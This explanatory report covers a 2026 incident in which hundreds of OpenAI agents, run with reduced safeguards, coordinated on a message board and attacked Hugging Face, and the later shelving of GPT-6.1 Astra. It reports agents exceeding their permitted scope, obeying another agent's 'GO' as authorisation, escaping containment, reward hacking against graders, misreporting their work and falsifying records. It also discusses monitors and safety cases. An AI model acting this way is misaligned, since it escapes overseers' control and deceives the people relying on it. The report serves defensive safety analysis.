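Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an investigation by two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

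About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One wrote that its actions against Hugging Face were "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but continued in order to get a solution. Another stopped because its instructions covered only the test target. It resumed after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating that message as authorisation.

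METR concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they believed it would help everyone on the message board and were generally inclined to help other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. Some declined, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total, although most of the others may never have faced the choice.

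The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that same model. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made some of the behaviour look more innocent than it was.

### What the incident does not establish

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, so the attack doesn't show how its products behave in ordinary use. The agents ran without OpenAI's monitoring and without the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's standard software and system prompt could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

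OpenAI also replayed the incident with its newer monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but a replay tests monitors on an incident their designers have already studied.

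The attack is also weak evidence about rater error. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary cause, and in tasks like these a program usually determines whether the agent has succeeded. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and training reinforced this behaviour. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original and received a high reward. A task reward that scores cheating too highly can produce such behaviour even if every human label is correct.

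The agents also wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found their answers. They had already worked out the answers, but spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A developer who audited only the real grader would not have predicted this motive.

OpenAI lists other causes, including agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks and training in teamwork that carried over to agents meant to work alone. Its account does not separate the effect of human preference labels from the effect of task rewards. METR's remit did not include the training or the safeguards, so OpenAI is the only source for this part of the explanation.

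### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also misreported what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in it than in its predecessor.

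Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. But it had also become better at finishing hard tasks instead of stopping short. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles.

A small invented example shows why the two goals conflict. A grader gives 1 point for a finished task and 0.2 for stopping to ask. It deducts 2 points when it notices that the agent exceeded its permissions. If it notices a share *q* of violations, an agent that can finish only by breaking the rules earns more by stopping when

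$$1 - 2q < 0.2$$

which requires the grader to notice more than 40% of violations. Raising the reward for stopping to 0.8 lowers that threshold to 10%. But an agent with a permitted approach that works 60% of the time would then also earn more by stopping, since trying brings only 0.6 on average. The developer has made the agent safer and lazier with the same change.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had shown a related problem. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it completed an out-of-scope attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but proceeded because it was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's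 standard safeguards and noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour.

In a separate incident on 20 September, a research model still in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though a person or an automatic rule still has to give that order.

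Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

### Knowing a rule and being unable to break it

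Security practitioners and OpenAI emphasize different things. Krell argued in Dark Reading in August 2026 that a model's knowledge of the rules is not a control. The agents that wrote down a limit and then ignored it support his view. A security team learns very little from testing whether a model can state a rule if the model can break that rule in the next step.

The Indian Express reported in September that OpenAI called alignment training the first line of defence. Alignment training, which includes RLHF, trains a model to act as its developer and users intend. Some evidence supports OpenAI's view. A few agents refused to join the attack, and the hundredfold reduction came partly from a system prompt, which is only text that the model reads. But OpenAI measured the prompt and the surrounding software together, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt contributed.

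*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes how the company divided its safety work in August: alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security measures limit what a model can reach. In November OpenAI accepted that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and said it relies heavily on isolation during research. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats alignment as the only safeguard.

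The disagreement matters more after release. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become increasingly important as models gain broader access in deployment. Customers therefore receive a model when its developer relies less on isolation. Unless they limit its access themselves, following the NCSC's recommendation of least privilege, much of the protection depends on the model's training.

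Limits outside the model can also fail. In July, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the environment that was supposed to contain them, even though OpenAI had tested it. Krell's argument is a good reason to build such limits, but being outside the model doesn't guarantee that a limit will hold against a capable agent.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 29 September OpenAI published draft practices for reinforcement learning, built on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express describes the main measures:

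- **Alignment training:** Developers should clean training tasks with AI agents and manual checks, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test. Automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there.
- **Containment:** Developers should repeatedly attack their own isolated environments, using partly trained versions of the model, and close the gaps they find.
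- **Monitoring:** A live system should alert a person on call and pause a run before it does harm. Developers should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can later edit.

OpenAI wants developers to bring this evidence together in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these structured arguments to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that earlier levels did not have.

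Engineers in those older industries have to show that their safeguards won't all fail for the same reason. The July incident illustrates how hard that is for AI. If alignment, containment and monitoring each failed independently in one run out of 100, all three would fail together once in a million runs. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures had a cause that defeated all three, they would fail together about once in 1,000 runs. A single decision to run a test with reduced safeguards can be such a cause, because it removes monitoring just when the model has a difficult task and a reason to look for a way out.

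The September practices cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is similarly limited. It argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, but its definition of developers excludes firms that build products on someone else's model. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases as an internal process, but a bank that connects the model to its own files still needs an argument that its own system is safe enough.

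### A safety case for one claim

A software firm might want to claim, "This agent will not read files outside its project." This claim has no time limit or conditions, and it is almost certainly false, because even an ordinary program reads system files when it starts. A better version is, "During 2027, this version of the agent, running in our container, will not open any file outside the project folder and a fixed list of system files." A container is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access.

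RLHF can supply evidence for several parts of the argument, but each part has a gap.

| Part of the argument | Evidence from RLHF | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent normally stays in the project | Fewer outside reads after training than before | The firm's tasks may differ from the developer's |
| It asks when it needs a missing file | Raters preferred asking to searching elsewhere | Training may have included few tasks that the agent could not finish |
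| It accepts permission only from its user | Training penalised agents that obeyed false authorisations | Another agent or a document may make the claim in an unfamiliar way |
| It reports accurately what it read | Raters preferred honest reports | Raters may have seen the report but not the file accesses |

The first row is the easiest to measure, but even there the evidence is limited. Finding no violations in 3,000 tests would put the rate below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a firm that gives its agent 500 tasks a day could still have up to about 180 violations a year.

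The average can also hide problems concentrated in certain kinds of task. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Similarly, a hypothetical coding agent might look outside its project on 5% of the tasks for which a file is missing. If 1% of the developer's test tasks lacked a file, the overall violation rate would be one in 2,000, and a test of 3,000 tasks would have a 22% chance of finding no violation. But a firm moving its code, with a file missing in half its tasks, would see a violation in one task out of 40.

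Long tasks add failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. A newer version can also be worse than the last, as GPT-6.1 Astra was at staying within scope.

The firm can close most of these gaps by giving the container access only to the project folder and the listed system files. The argument then depends mainly on a configuration that the firm's own engineers can inspect and attack, and on evidence that the agent cannot escape the container. The operating system should record file accesses where the agent cannot alter the records. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified parts of them, although every case it found was a small and obvious test.

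RLHF is still useful in this safety case. An agent that seldom tries to leave its folder gives the container fewer chances to fail, and the container can't stop the agent from misusing files it is allowed to read. Someone at the firm then has to accept the residual risk.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

The firm could fill more of the gaps if it knew how the developer had trained the model. Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should disclose such information. They divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which developers can address within RLHF by using better methods, and fundamental ones, which also need some other approach.

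They considered careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters and raters' limited view of what a model did to be tractable problems. The fundamental problems include tasks too difficult for people to judge, answers that mislead raters, a single reward for people with different values, and reward hacking. Disclosure can show whether a developer has dealt with the tractable problems. It can't remove the fundamental ones, but it can help a customer find out where they are likely to affect its own use.

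Casper and colleagues asked developers of models for high-stakes uses to report how they selected and trained raters, how they chose examples, what form the feedback took, and how they checked its quality and consistency. They also asked how the reward model handled disagreement and performed in tests, including deliberate attacks. Developers would also report tests of the finished policy, audits, expected failures and monitoring plans. They could give this information to auditors if publishing it would be a problem.

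By 2026 developers were publishing a good deal about their finished models, such as Anthropic's prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5. Customers can also learn something about the intended standard from developers' published principles for model behaviour, but not about the instructions that raters received.

Developers publish less about the labels. Outsiders cannot tell how much human judgments counted towards the reward for Claude Opus 5, whereas the InstructGPT researchers described their raters, instructions and agreement rates in 2022. Developers may have good commercial reasons for saying less now, and details of a grader could help someone exploit it, but they could still answer questions from an auditor or a large customer in confidence.

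### Questions for a supplier

A downstream security team could ask:

1. Who judged answers about security, how many of them had security training, and how often did they agree with each other and with their own earlier labels?
2. What did the instructions tell raters and AI judges to prefer when an agent could not finish a task without exceeding its permissions?
3. How much of the reward came from hired raters, users' ratings, AI judges and automatic checks?
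4. How does the reward model score security advice that engineers have already shown to be wrong by attacking it?
5. How often did the agent leave its permitted scope when a task was impossible?
6. Which system prompt, tools and safeguards were active in the published tests, and which of them come with the product?
7. How does this version compare with the previous one at staying within scope, and how much notice will customers get before the next?
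8. Does any safety case cover deployment, and can the customer or its auditor read it?

The fifth and sixth questions are probably the most useful for agents, because they are about the conditions that mattered most in July. A supplier that has run the tests can answer them without revealing anything about its raters.

If the supplier will not answer, the team can sometimes measure the behaviour itself. To check the claim about files, it could remove a necessary file from each of 300 of its own tasks and count how often the agent looks outside the project. If the agent never does so in 300 independent tasks, the rate on such tasks is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The team cannot learn the raters' instructions or the reward weights this way, so its safety case should list them as unknown.
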